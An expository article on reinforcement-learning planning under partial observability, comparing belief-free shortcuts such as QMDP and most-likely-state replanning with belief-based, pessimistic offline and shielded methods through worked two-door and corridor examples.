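# Planning under partial observability in reinforcement learning: ignoring what is unknown or keeping a belief about it

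## What does it mean to plan when part of the world is hidden?

Planning under partial observability means choosing actions when the agent cannot see everything that affects their outcomes. In this field, an agent is any program or machine that acts repeatedly in an environment and collects rewards, which are numbers that score the results. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that looks for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. Much of its basic theory assumes that the agent sees the complete state of its environment at every step, but that assumption often fails outside board games and simulators.

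*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) opens with a robot in a large office building. The robot sometimes overshoots when it moves, and sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner because of sensor errors. It may be almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of the building but not know whether it is on the fourth floor or the seventh. It can act as though it were in the most likely place, or it can keep track of its uncertainty and sometimes use a move to gather information, for instance by reading a sign on the wall. Most methods in this field derive from one of these two options, though the connection is not always clear-cut.

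### From full to partial observability

When the agent can see the full state of the world, the standard model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set *S* of states, a set *A* of actions, a transition function *T* and a reward function *R*. *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) is the probability that the world moves to state *s′* when the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, and *R*(*s*, *a*) is the expected immediate reward for taking that action. Most treatments add a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and multiply a reward *t* steps away by γ^*t*. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and the best policy has the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

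The outcomes of actions in an MDP can be random, but the agent always knows the current state. An MDP also has the Markov property, meaning that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and the chosen action. The agent can therefore ignore how it reached the current state when choosing what to do next.

In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the agent can no longer see the state. The model adds a set Ω of observations and an observation function *O*, where *O*(*s′*, *a*, *o*) is the probability that the agent observes *o* after action *a* leads to state *s′*. The full tuple is (*S*, *A*, *T*, *R*, Ω, *O*). The state still changes as before, but the agent receives only *o*, and observations do not have the Markov property. Two different pasts can end in the same observation but require different actions.

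Kaelbling and colleagues use a four-square corridor to show the difficulty. The goal is the third square from the left. The agent can try to move east or west. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and in the opposite direction with probability 0.1, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. The agent should go east from the first two squares and west from the fourth, but those three squares look identical.

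Suppose that the agent starts in one of the three look-alike squares at random. Some arithmetic on those probabilities gives the price of forgetting:

| What the agent goes by | Rule | Average moves to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The true state | East from squares 1 and 2, west from square 4 | 1.6 |
| The latest observation | Always east | 4.5 |
| The latest observation and a random draw | East three times in four | 2.9 |
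| A count of its own moves | East, east, west, and repeat | 2.3 |

"Always east" is the best fixed rule for an agent that acts only on its latest observation, but it does badly because an agent that starts in the fourth square can reach the goal only when a move slips. Adding randomness helps, as Kaelbling and colleagues remark of such agents in general, because the agent no longer repeats the same move every time. The agent that counts to three does better than either the fixed or the random agent, though it has the same sensor and adds only a memory of its past moves.

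A policy for a POMDP has to choose actions based on the history of actions and observations so far. In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability*, Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2025) define a policy that takes the last *L* actions and observations as input. The number of possible histories grows quickly (with two actions and two observations, there are over a million after ten steps), so a practical agent has to compress them. The classical compression is the belief state, a probability distribution over the possible hidden states given the history. The alternative is to train a neural network to retain whatever proves useful.

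### Four kinds of knowledge gap

The only thing the agent in a classical POMDP doesn't know is which state it is in. Kaelbling and colleagues assume the agent has a "complete and correct model" of the world's dynamics and rewards, so it knows every possible state, the effects of every action, the reliability of its own sensors and the value of every outcome.

Real agents lack more than that. *MINT* (Fang, Imani and Lan, 2026), a paper about an agent that asks a person yes-or-no questions, uses the term "knowledge gap" for any unknown that changes the transition probabilities or the rewards. A gap *u* replaces the single functions *T* and *R* with two sets of candidates, and the agent does not know which candidates are the true ones. The term is useful and extends naturally to a hidden state, but it groups together unknowns that need very different treatment. A household robot whose owner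 wants a cup illustrates at least four of them.

If a robot's model includes a cup's location but the robot doesn't know which of three drawers the cup is in, the location is a hidden state. In *Seeing is Believing* (2025), a paper on robot planning, a fact such as whether a cup is empty can be true, false or unknown, and the robot can take actions solely to find out whether an unknown fact is true. A POMDP can also represent how confident the agent is, which a bare "unknown" cannot. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that an agent that is fairly sure of a lock's combination might reasonably try it before looking it up.

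The second gap concerns dynamics. The robot finds an unfamiliar coffee machine with a button that it can see and press, but it does not know what the button does. Jeen and colleagues test a version of this in simulated walking robots by changing the body's mass and damping without telling the agent. The designer can often turn this gap into the first kind, but only if they can list the things the button might do. What the button does then becomes one more hidden part of the state, one that never changes. Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021) observe in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* that several problems usually studied separately fit the POMDP framework, including robustness to altered dynamics and generalisation to new environments.

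Third, the model may leave something out altogether, which can happen in two ways that are easy to confuse. In the first, the robot knows what cups are but not how many the house contains. *Integrating Human-Provided Information Into Belief State Representation Using Dynamic Factorization* (2018) calls such settings "open domains", where the agent knows the types of object and their properties in advance but not which objects exist. The robot can handle a new cup without much trouble because it has a template for cups and can fill in another copy.

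The problem is worse when the robot's model lacks a relevant concept altogether. *Domain Concretization from Examples* (Sharma, Medikeri and Zhang, 2020) describes a robot that delivers freshly printed parts from a 3D printer to a worker, but whose model has no concept of temperature. A human teacher demonstrates the job by applying coolant to a hot part and then delivering it. The robot registers only that the part became wet and was then delivered. Nothing in its model requires the part to be wet, so the coolant seems unnecessary, and its optimal plan is to deliver the part immediately. A household robot with no concept of temperature would likewise hand its owner a hot cup straight from the microwave.

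Finally, the goal itself may be unknown. If the owner says "the usual, please", the robot would not know whether to make tea or coffee, even with a perfect inventory of the kitchen and a manual for every appliance. It is missing information about the reward function *R*, which it cannot get by opening more drawers.

### Known and unknown unknowns

Another distinction cuts across these four kinds, between things we know we do not know and things we do not know that we do not know. Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made it famous in an answer to a journalist on 12 February 2002. *An Introduction to Inductive Statistical Inference* (2018) quotes his remark and makes the distinction precise by separating a decision-maker's ignorance about the probabilities of the listed states of the world from ignorance about whether the list is complete.

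A known unknown is a quantity that is in the agent's model but whose value the agent does not know. An unknown unknown affects the outcome but is missing from the model. Which drawer holds the cup is a known unknown, and so is what the button does, if the robot has a list of things buttons do. Temperature is an unknown unknown for the delivery robot. Goals can be either. A robot may be unsure whether its owner wants the cup for tea or coffee, which is a known unknown, but its model may not include the possibility that the owner wants it for rinsing paintbrushes.

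Sharma and colleagues use the distinction to argue that POMDP methods cannot handle their problem. A belief state assigns a probability to each state in the model. If the model leaves out a feature, it has no separate states for situations that differ only in that feature, so the belief state cannot divide probability among them. The observation function is incomplete for the same reason.

There is also a middle position, in which an agent suspects that it is unaware of something. Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010) model this in *MDPs with Unawareness*. Their agent starts out knowing only some of the available actions, and a special "explore" action may reveal another. The model includes the probability of a discovery, given how many actions remain undiscovered and how many attempts have failed so far. That probability can rise with each failure, as when someone hunting for the power button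 on a new phone has fewer places left to look, or fall, as when a mathematician begins to doubt that a proof exists. If the agent does not suspect that anything is missing, it just carries on with the actions it knows, and Halpern and colleagues see nothing to analyse. In *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (2019), the agent learns of new actions and state variables from an expert's advice instead of chance exploration.

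Halpern and colleagues seem less concerned than Sharma and colleagues about agents being unaware of some states. They hold that this causes no major problems, because an agent that reaches an unlisted state can add it and continue with standard techniques. This is right as long as the agent notices that the state is new. The delivery robot cannot tell a hot part from a cool one, so it will not notice a new state however often it visits the printer.

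### Two families, as one group divides them

Fang and colleagues sort the existing methods for partial observability into two families. The first ignores what the agent doesn't know or tries to keep it small. It includes agents that do not explicitly model what they cannot see, as well as conservative and safe planning. Fang and colleagues cite Meng, Gorbet and Kulić (2021) on memory-based reinforcement learning, Ni and colleagues, and Zhang and others (2025) on collaborating with unknown agents. A fourth citation appears only as a question mark in the preprint. The second family keeps an internal representation of the uncertainty, or plans over a range of possible states. Its examples are Wang and others (2023) for latent belief states, which a network learns instead of computing them by Bayes' rule, and Gu and others (2021) for Bayesian inference. Ghosh and others (2021) are cited for ensembles,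 which measure uncertainty by how much separately trained models disagree. The second family also includes robust planning, which looks for the best worst-case result over a stated set of models.

They write that both approaches "do not apply to any knowledge gaps", with unseen objects and unknown goals as their examples, and that neither can get the missing information from a person. By "any" they presumably mean "every kind of", since the purpose of a belief is to handle hidden state.

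The paper offers no argument beyond that sentence at that point, and its experiments do not supply the missing support. Fang and colleagues compare their method with large language models, two standard reinforcement learning algorithms (DQN and PPO), and a variant that asks a human expert for the right action. The baselines include none of the six works they name in the two families. Their "unseen objects" are also more constrained than the phrase suggests. The sets of states and actions are fixed in advance, and each unknown object has a predefined template with fields for whether it affects transitions or rewards, how it does so, and between what minimum and maximum. By the definitions above, such an object is a known unknown. The claim may well be true of less constrained objects, but it needs support from elsewhere.

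This classification comes from one group, and some methods fit it badly. The clearest case is Ni and colleagues' recurrent networks, which pass a hidden vector from each step to the next. Jeen and colleagues describe such memory, in both Ni's work and Meng's, as a compressed history that approximates the true state. That sounds much more like keeping an internal representation than ignoring what is unknown. Robust planning is grouped with Bayesian inference in the second family, although it needs no probabilities over its models and its caution has more in common with the conservative methods in the first. The first family also combines nearly opposite approaches, since an agent that ignores what it cannot see will open a door that a conservative agent will leave shut.

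Still, Fang and colleagues' distinction is a reasonable place to start because it separates methods by whether the agent keeps any representation of its own uncertainty.

### The two-door problem

A small example lets us quantify these differences. A prize is equally likely to be behind the left door or the right door, and it does not move. At each step, the agent can open either door, look, or wait.

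| Action | If the prize is on the left | If the prize is on the right | What the agent observes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the left door | +10, episode ends | −20, episode ends | Nothing further |
| Open the right door | −20, episode ends | +10, episode ends | Nothing further |
| Look | −1 | −1 | The name of a door, correct 85% of the time |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

The agent may look or wait as often as it likes. Each look has an 85% chance of identifying the correct door, regardless of which door that is and what earlier looks showed. The discount factor is 0.9, so the first action's reward counts in full, the second's counts for 0.9 of its value, the third's for 0.81, and so on. The agent knows all of these rules. It also knows that the only thing it is missing is the hidden state, which is which door is correct.

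The problem is a variant of the "tiger" problem of Kaelbling and colleagues, who had already used it in a 1994 conference paper, according to the online collection *POMDP Example Domains*. In the original, a tiger waits behind one door and a large reward behind the other, and the agent listens for the tiger instead of looking for the prize. The reward of 10, the penalty of 1 and the 85% accuracy are the same. But opening the tiger's door carries a penalty of 100, and after either door opens, the tiger moves to a random door and the game continues. The original also has no action without a penalty for an agent that does not want to open a door, so the agent has to listen and take the penalty of 1.

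## What goes wrong when an agent plans as if nothing were hidden?

MDPs are much easier to solve than POMDPs, so an agent may plan as though the hidden part of the world were visible. It can treat its latest observation as the full state, or guess the hidden state and plan as though the guess were right. It can also keep an exact belief but assume that all its uncertainty will disappear after the next action. These shortcuts work well in some problems and very badly in others.

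### Treating the observation as the state

A memoryless policy picks its action from the latest observation alone. In the corridor with three look-alike squares, the best fixed memoryless policy took nearly three times as many moves as an agent that could see its true position. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) proves that the loss has no upper limit, even if the agent confuses only two states.

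Their example has two states that look the same and two actions. In each state, one action earns a reward of *R* and takes the agent to the other state, while the other action costs *R* and leaves the agent where it is. The good action in one state is the bad action in the other. An agent that always repeats the same action therefore earns *R* at most once. It then lands in the state where that action is bad, and stays there. With *R* = 10 and a discount factor of 0.9, the totals are:

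| Policy | Rewards | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| See the state and pick the good action | *R* at every step | 100 |
| Repeat one action, from the lucky start | *R* once, then −*R* for ever | −80 |
| Toss a coin at every step | 0 on average | 0 |
| Alternate the two actions, from the unlucky start | −*R* once, then *R* for ever | 80 |

The gap between the first two rows is 2γ*R*/(1 − γ), which is 180 here, and it grows in proportion to *R*. Singh and colleagues conclude that there is no reason to expect ordinary reinforcement learning to do only slightly worse when a small part of the state is hidden.

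The coin toss does better than any fixed rule, which cannot happen in an MDP. Every finite MDP has a best policy that is deterministic, so learning algorithms designed for MDPs usually look for one. Singh and colleagues compare the hidden state to an opponent's unknown move in a zero-sum game, where the best strategy may also be random. But randomness only stops the losses in this example. Alternating the actions recovers most of the possible reward, and all it requires is that the agent remember what it did last. (Recurrent policies learn what to remember.)

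The "best" memoryless policy is also harder to define. In an MDP, one policy can maximise the value of every state at once. Singh and colleagues construct a four-state problem in which making an action more likely in one observation raises the value of a second observation and lowers the value of a third. They suggest maximising the average reward per step instead of the discounted total, though they admit that their definition of an optimal policy is somewhat arbitrary. Even with an agreed objective, finding the optimal memoryless policy is NP-hard, a result that *Learning Policies with External Memory* attributes to Littman. This means that no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

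Q-learning, a standard algorithm for learning from experience, estimates the value of an action by adding the immediate reward to the estimated value of the best next action. If the agent applies it to observations instead of states, the estimates depend on how the agent behaved during training, because its behaviour determines how often each hidden state lies behind a given observation. Methods that look only one step ahead can also miss differences in later rewards. Singh and colleagues describe an example in which two starting positions lead to two states that look the same, neither with any immediate reward. One position reliably leads to a reward of 2 a step later and the other does not, but a one-step method gives both the same value because what follows them looks the same.

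These are worst cases. *Learning Policies with External Memory* notes that memoryless policies can do fairly well in many partially observable problems, and that algorithms that optimize total reward more directly often find good ones.

The two-door problem is one of the easier ones for a memoryless agent, which can follow the rule "if you have seen nothing, look; if you have just seen a sign of which door to open, open it". Looking gives a reward of −1. Opening the indicated door then gives an average reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 20 = 5.5, or 4.95 after discounting, so the rule earns 3.95 in total. The agent cannot look twice and check whether the results agree, because it has forgotten the first result by the time it gets the second.

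### Guessing the hidden state and replanning

Another shortcut is most-likely-state planning, in which the agent keeps a belief about the hidden state but plans only for the most probable one, then changes the plan if that guess turns out to be wrong. This is still a standard technique, and MIT's *Discrete partially observable domains* lecture slides (2025) include it alongside a similar approximation for observations.

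Most-likely-state planning ignores how bad a wrong guess would be. If the left door has probability *p* of hiding the prize, opening it earns 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only when *p* is above two-thirds. A most-likely-state planner opens the door whenever *p* is above one half, so at 60% it loses 2 on average. At the start of the two-door problem, the probabilities are equal, so the planner breaks the tie and opens a door at once, losing 5 on average.

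Robots often plan under the free-space assumption, which optimistically treats every unseen part of the map as passable. The robot takes the shortest route and replans when it meets an obstacle. For example, if a direct route is 10 metres long, a detour is 14 metres, and a blockage on the direct route only becomes visible after 8 metres, a robot that finds the route blocked travels 8 metres in, 8 metres back and 14 metres around, for a total of 30. Trying the direct route first is shorter on average only if the chance of a blockage is below 20%, but the robot tries it whatever the chance is. Here the worst result is 16 wasted metres. If the unseen stretch might contain a stairwell instead of a locked door, the same policy could destroy the robot.

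*Planning under Partial Observability by Classical Replanning* (Bonet and Geffner, 2011) lists the free-space assumption among the ideas related to its approach, which makes hopeful guesses about much more than maps. *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence* (Geffner, 2018) calls the scheme "planning under optimism" and illustrates it with the Wumpus world, a grid where an agent must find gold while avoiding pits and a monster. The agent does not know where any of these are, but it can feel a breeze next to a pit and smell a stench next to the monster.

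The planner first replaces each fact, such as "there is a pit in this square", with two facts about the agent's knowledge: "the agent knows there is a pit here" and "the agent knows there is no pit here". If neither holds, the agent doesn't know whether there is a pit. The planner then splits each sensing action into two ordinary actions, one for each possible reading, so it can choose whichever reading suits the plan. This removes all uncertainty from the planning problem, so a classical planner (one for fully known, deterministic problems) can solve it. The agent follows the plan until a real reading differs from the chosen one, then adds the new fact to its knowledge and plans again. A language model makes a similar guess when it fills in a missing fact before planning an errand, though it often keeps no record of the guess.

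Geffner reports that this method solves 15 by 15 Wumpus grids quickly and consistently, while few planners that handle the uncertainty directly can scale to larger grids. It does not solve every game of Minesweeper, where working out what the revealed numbers imply is NP-hard and the planner uses faster but incomplete inference. The method is guaranteed to reach the goal if the problem has no dead ends and "belief width 1", a condition that limits how many hidden facts the agent must reason about together.

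This kind of replanning can also work without optimism. *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions* (Brafman and Shani, 2014) presents a planner called SDR (Sample, Determinize, Replan), which picks one of the states that are still possible and assumes that every sensor reading will be what that state would produce. In one of the paper's examples, a patient may have any of several diseases, each with its own test and treatment. SDR picks a disease and plans to run its test and then, assuming a positive result, give the matching treatment. If the test is negative, SDR rules that disease out and picks another.

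SDR assumes the patient has a particular disease but still tests for it, because Brafman and Shani require the agent to *know* that an action's preconditions hold before taking it. The planner uses the assumed disease to predict the test result, but the agent cannot treat the patient until it has ruled out the other possibilities. Since the rules of the problem already require this information, the planner does not have to work out what it is worth.

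Brafman and Shani also prove that an idealised version of SDR, which tracks every possible state, must succeed if the agent always has a way to reach the goal and know that it has done so, whatever the true state is. Each failed plan rules out at least one possible starting state, so the agent can fail only a limited number of times. A fatal mistake breaks the condition. Less obviously, so can a switch that the agent can flip but never see. If the goal is for the switch to be on, the agent is always at most one flip away from success but can never know whether it has succeeded.

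The proof also assumes deterministic actions and perfectly accurate sensors. In such a world, guessing and replanning is reasonable when mistakes do little harm and the agent can undo them, since each wrong guess takes a little time and provides some information. But in the two-door problem, opening the wrong door carries a penalty of 20 and ends the episode, and the look is right only 85% of the time. If the agent must know where the prize is before opening a door and treats each look as certain, it looks once and opens the door indicated, earning the same 3.95 as the memoryless rule. If it accounts for the chance that a look is wrong, it never becomes certain and so never opens a door.

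### QMDP and the cost of expecting an answer

QMDP, a method from *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling, 1995), makes fuller use of the belief. According to the paper, existing techniques at the time could not find satisfactory policies for problems with more than a dozen states. QMDP and the other simple methods tested in the paper all found near-optimal policies for a selection of extremely small problems.

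QMDP starts by solving the problem as though the state were visible. This gives a value *V*(*s*) for each state, and a value for each action in each state:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) *V*(*s′*), summed over the next states *s′*.

The agent then averages these values over its current belief *b* and takes the action with the highest score:

score(*b*, *a*) = Σ *b*(*s*) *Q*(*s*, *a*), summed over the states *s*.

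QMDP correctly accounts for the agent's uncertainty about the current state. Its mistake is to use *V*(*s′*), the value of the next state to an agent that can see it. This assumes that the agent will know the state exactly after one more step.

In the two-door problem, an agent that could see the prize would open the correct door and earn 10, so *V* is 10 in both states. With the prize equally likely to be behind either door, the scores are:

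| Action | Value if the prize is on the left | Value if the prize is on the right | QMDP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the left door | 10 | −20 | −5 |
| Open the right door | −20 | 10 | −5 |
| Look | −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Wait | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 9 | 9 |

Waiting has the highest score, so the agent waits. It learns nothing, so its belief stays at 50–50 and the next calculation gives the same result. The agent waits forever and earns 0, though it always expects to earn 9. It keeps a perfectly accurate belief, which would put it in the second of Fang and colleagues' two families. Yet it does worse than the memoryless rule that looks once and forgets, because it does not plan for how its belief might change.

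The observation function *O* does not appear in either formula, so a look would score 8 whether it always indicated the right door or picked one at random. QMDP assumes that the agent will find out which door is right anyway, so it assigns no value to the look's answer and never gives up reward to get information.

Arora, Choudhury and Scherer (2018), in *Hindsight is Only 50/50*, try to identify in advance the problems where planning as if nothing were hidden does harm. They define the expected value of information as the average value of the agent's situation after an observation, minus its value before. This is never negative, because the agent can always ignore the observation. They then consider "informative actions", which produce observations but would never be taken by an agent that could see the state. If the expected value of information from such an action exceeds the reward the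 agent gives up to take it, they argue, QMDP and similar methods lose at least the difference.

In one example from Arora and colleagues, a drone searches for a car in a nine-cell grid. The drone loses 1 point for moving to a neighbouring cell and 2 for climbing to see the whole grid, and it earns 100 only by reaching the car's cell. A planner given the car's location would never climb, and they argue that QMDP will not climb either, even without that information.

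Their claim that these methods never take an informative action is too strong. In their version of the tiger problem, opening the right door gives a reward of 100, opening the wrong door gives 0, and listening gives −1 and always reveals where the tiger is. By their own formula, opening a door scores 50 and listening scores 99, so QMDP would listen. It would do so only because listening delays the decision, for a small penalty, until a time when it assumes the uncertainty will be gone, but the agent would still learn where the tiger is.

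The same thing happens in the two-door problem if the agent cannot wait. QMDP gives looking a score of 8, and opening a door scores higher only when the agent is over 93% sure. One look makes it 85% sure and two looks that agree make it 97% sure, so QMDP keeps looking until one door has two more answers in its favour than the other. It earns about 4.5 on average, compared with 0 when waiting is allowed. If the looks gave random answers, it would look forever and lose 10 in total, twice the average loss from opening a door immediately.

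QMDP's scores are also too high in general. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) proves that a QMDP update never gives a lower value than the exact update for a POMDP. The "fast informed bound" lies between the two. It bases the agent's next action on the observation rather than the next state, but still works out that choice separately for each possible current state, as though the agent knew which one it was in. Because the prize never moves, knowing the current state is as good as knowing the next one, so looking still scores 8 and waiting still scores 9.

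Arora and colleagues acknowledge that methods of this kind work well when the actions that earn rewards also provide the information the agent needs. They cite successful uses in robot manipulation and in shared autonomy, where a person and a robot control a machine together. QMDP gives a robot no reason to look for signs, but this may not matter if the robot passes readable ones on its way to the goal.

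## How does conservative planning stay safe without modelling the unknown?

In conservative planning, the agent treats the unknown as harmful, whereas a robot planning under the free-space assumption treats whatever it cannot see as harmless. The conservative agent takes only actions whose results it can support with data or verified facts, and it penalises or forbids the rest. It can therefore plan without working out what the unknown contains, though it still needs some kind of model to identify the limits of its knowledge.

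### Pessimism about a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience, such as driving logs, and cannot try actions itself. Its value estimates tend to be too optimistic because it estimates the value of every action, including actions that never occur in the data, and then picks the highest estimate. Suppose ten untried actions are all worth 0, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 5 too high or 5 too low. The chance that at least one action appears to be worth 5 is 99.9%. An agent that could act would try that action and correct the mistake, but an offline agent keeps the mistake and uses it to estimate the value of earlier actions.

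Several methods from 2020 counter this with deliberate pessimism. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, learn a model of the environment from the data and train the agent inside that model with a reduced reward:

*r̃*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) − λ*u*(*s*, *a*)

Here *u*(*s*, *a*) estimates how wrong the model may be about what follows action *a* in state *s*, and λ sets how heavily that error is penalised. If no single reward is larger than *r*max, the total discounted future reward is at most *r*max/(1 − γ). If the model's next-state probabilities are off by at most *u*, the resulting error in future value, discounted by one step, is therefore at most *u*γ*r*max/(1 − γ). Setting λ = γ*r*max/(1 − γ) makes the penalty cover this worst-case error at every step.

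Yu and colleagues prove that, with this λ, a policy's expected total in the penalised model is never higher than its expected total in the real environment, so the agent can safely maximise the penalised total. The resulting policy will do at least as well as any other policy, minus 2λ times the model error that the other policy would encounter. It should therefore do about as well as the policy that collected the data, since the model is most accurate in the places that policy visited.

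With γ = 0.99, the theoretical λ is 99 times *r*max, so an error estimate of just 0.01 cancels almost all of the largest possible reward. In practice, Yu and colleagues let the user choose λ. They also have no true upper limit on the error, so they train several models and use the largest standard deviation that any of them predicts. They acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee. It also doesn't separate ignorance from ordinary randomness, so it penalizes the agent for a coin toss even if the data describe the coin perfectly.

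*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a hard cutoff instead of a soft penalty. A detector labels a state and action "known" only if the model's next-state probabilities are guaranteed to be close to the real ones. In the agent's model, every other combination leads to an extra state called HALT, which the agent can never leave and which gives a reward of −κ at every step. The main theorem sets κ to the largest possible reward, which makes HALT as bad as the worst possible future in the environment. In practice, the detector consists of four models, and a combination counts as unknown if any two of their predictions differ by more than a threshold. The user has to choose this threshold, as with λ in MOPO. Yu and colleagues point out that a soft penalty lets an agent take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states, which HALT prevents.

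Conservative Q-learning, from Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, needs no model of the environment. It lowers the values of the actions that the new policy favours and raises the values of the actions in the data, with a factor α that sets the strength. In a problem with only one step, it subtracts

α(π(*a*)/*d*(*a*) − 1)

from the value of action *a*, where π(*a*) is how often the new policy takes the action and *d*(*a*) is how often it occurs in the data. Suppose that the data contain a bold action 10% of the time and a timid one 90% of the time, and that the new policy takes each half the time. The bold action loses 4α and the timid one gains 0.44α, so the policy's average value falls by 1.78α. A single action may still look too good, but Kumar and colleagues prove that the policy's average value will not be too high if α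 is large enough.

### What pessimism costs

The table compares these methods on simulated robots that run, hop and walk. A random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. The figures come from Yu and colleagues and from a later comparison by Kidambi and colleagues. The last column covers one dataset, which mixes experience from an expert hopper and a weaker one.

| Method | Average over 12 datasets | Hopper with some expert data |
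|---|---|---|
| Copy the actions in the data | 25 | 112 |
| Learned model, no penalty | 24 | 56 |
| MOPO | 37 | 24 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 55 | 111 |
| MOReL | 64 | 109 |

MOPO's penalty helps on average, but on the hopper dataset MOPO does far worse than simple copying. It also does worse there than the same method without a penalty, though the unpenalised score varied a lot between runs. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) says that good uncertainty estimates and a well-chosen λ should in theory lead only to safe improvements, but that in practice MOPO often fails to reach expert level even when the dataset contains expert behaviour. Conservative Q-learning has a related weakness. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that, on two simulated tasks that mix expert and random data, the method performs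 worse as the share of random data rises. This may be because good actions become rarer in the data and, by the formula above, the method then lowers their values more.

A pessimistic agent can still move beyond its data. Yu and colleagues took recordings of a simulated cheetah learning to run and changed the reward so that the cheetah also had to jump. The best recorded attempt would have scored 1,809 under the new reward. MOPO scored 4,017, and the version without a penalty scored 2,971. The agent could move beyond the data because the penalty depends on the model's estimated error, which can be small even for unrecorded movements.

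Missed gains are harder to avoid when the agent has no data on an option. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, give an agent a choice between two slot machines, with data on only one of them, which pays out half the time. The agent's models disagree roughly ten times as much about the other machine, so a large enough λ makes the agent play the familiar one forever. If the unfamiliar machine always paid out, the agent would earn only half of what it could have and never find out.

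Some of this loss comes from the data, not the pessimism. Kidambi and colleagues prove that on some problems every offline method must fall short, because the best policy uses actions that are missing from the data. Their bound for MOReL multiplies the loss by γ^*T*, where *T* is the step at which the best policy first needs such an action. With γ = 0.9, this factor is 0.59 if that happens at step 5, but only 0.005 if it happens at step 50.

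These methods are still widely used. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, presents penalised rewards and pessimistic models as the usual protection against a faulty model. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO's penalty for real robots, and *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a method equivalent to planning with a HALT state, but without the negative reward.

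The main challenge to conservatism concerns agents that keep learning after training. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call conservatism the field's dominant design principle, but argue that it suits agents that stop learning once they are in use. If an agent keeps learning, an action it has almost ruled out may be hard to recover later, even if it would have turned out well. They add that an agent can stay risk-averse while learning from new evidence. The slot machine player could try the other machine once or twice because a bad result would cost very little, but a hospital would need a better reason to try an unfamiliar dose.

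### Shields

A shield removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses. The agent learns as usual but can pick only from the remaining actions. If the state is visible, the shield can check each action against a list of forbidden states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) addresses the case where the state is not visible.

Their shield keeps a belief support, which is the set of all states the world could be in, without their probabilities. After each action and observation, the shield lists every state the agent could have reached from the old set, then deletes those that could not have produced the observation. It allows an action only if, whatever the agent observes next, the new set still leaves the agent a way to stay safe.

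The shield loses nothing by ignoring probabilities, because the chance of entering a forbidden state must be exactly zero. A state with a probability of one in a million counts as much as a state with a probability of one half. The designer therefore does not need to know any transition probabilities or rewards, only which transitions are possible. If the aim is just to avoid forbidden states, the list may include transitions that never happen, but it must not omit any that do. (The sentence that introduces this theorem in the paper has the condition the wrong way round. The formal definition is clear.)

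A shield does model part of the unknown. Fang and colleagues place conservative and safe planning among the methods that ignore what the agent does not know or keep it small, but this shield updates a representation of the hidden state at every step. Its guarantee also depends on the designer's list, because the shield cannot block a transition that the designer did not think to include.

Carr and colleagues report that their shielded agents stay safe while they learn and often learn faster, because they waste less time on bad actions. Giving the agent the set of possible states without the shield helps less and does not keep it safe, because the set describes only what has happened so far, not what an action might lead to. Without a shield, even fully trained agents sometimes act unsafely. Carr and colleagues also suggest removing the shield gradually after training if the forbidden states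 are merely undesirable. This makes sense for a robot that might bump into a chair, but it gives up the safety guarantee.

A shield that only avoids forbidden states can end up blocking every action. Carr and colleagues therefore also require the agent to reach a goal with probability one, so that the shield keeps it out of dead ends. An agent that keeps trying all the allowed actions will then reach the goal eventually, though this may take arbitrarily long.

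### The two-door problem with verification

In the two-door problem, an agent that must verify where the prize is before opening a door never opens one, because any look may be wrong. A shield's set of possible states starts as {left, right}, and no look removes either state. After ten looks that all name the left door, the odds in its favour are more than 30 million to one, but the right door is still possible. The agent's best option is therefore to wait, which earns 0.

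Adding a goal does not help, because no policy can guarantee that the agent finds the prize without risking the wrong door. A shield therefore has no such policy to protect.

A less strict rule lets the agent open a door once it is confident enough. The agent looks until one door has enough more answers in its favour than the other:

| Confidence required | Lead needed | Chance of opening the wrong door | Average total |
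|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1 | 15% | 3.95 |
| 95% | 2 | 3% | 4.5 |
| 99% | 3 | 0.5% | 2.9 |
| 99.9% | 4 | 0.1% | 1.3 |
| 99.98% | 5 | 0.02% | −0.2 |
| Certainty | No lead is enough | 0 | 0 |

With a penalty of 20, caution beyond 95% reduces the agent's total reward. At 99.98%, the agent loses so much reward by looking that it would have done better to wait.

If the penalty for opening the wrong door rises to 1,000, the 99.9% rule becomes the best one and earns about 0.7. Above roughly 2,300, every rule that ever opens a door loses on average, so even an agent with a perfect belief should wait for ever. It is then right to require certainty and give up the prize of 10 to avoid the loss. The best argument for conservative planning is that some errors, usually irreversible ones, are so much worse than the possible gain that refusing to act is the best policy. The weakness of always requiring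 certainty is that the agent also refuses to act when the penalty is only 20.
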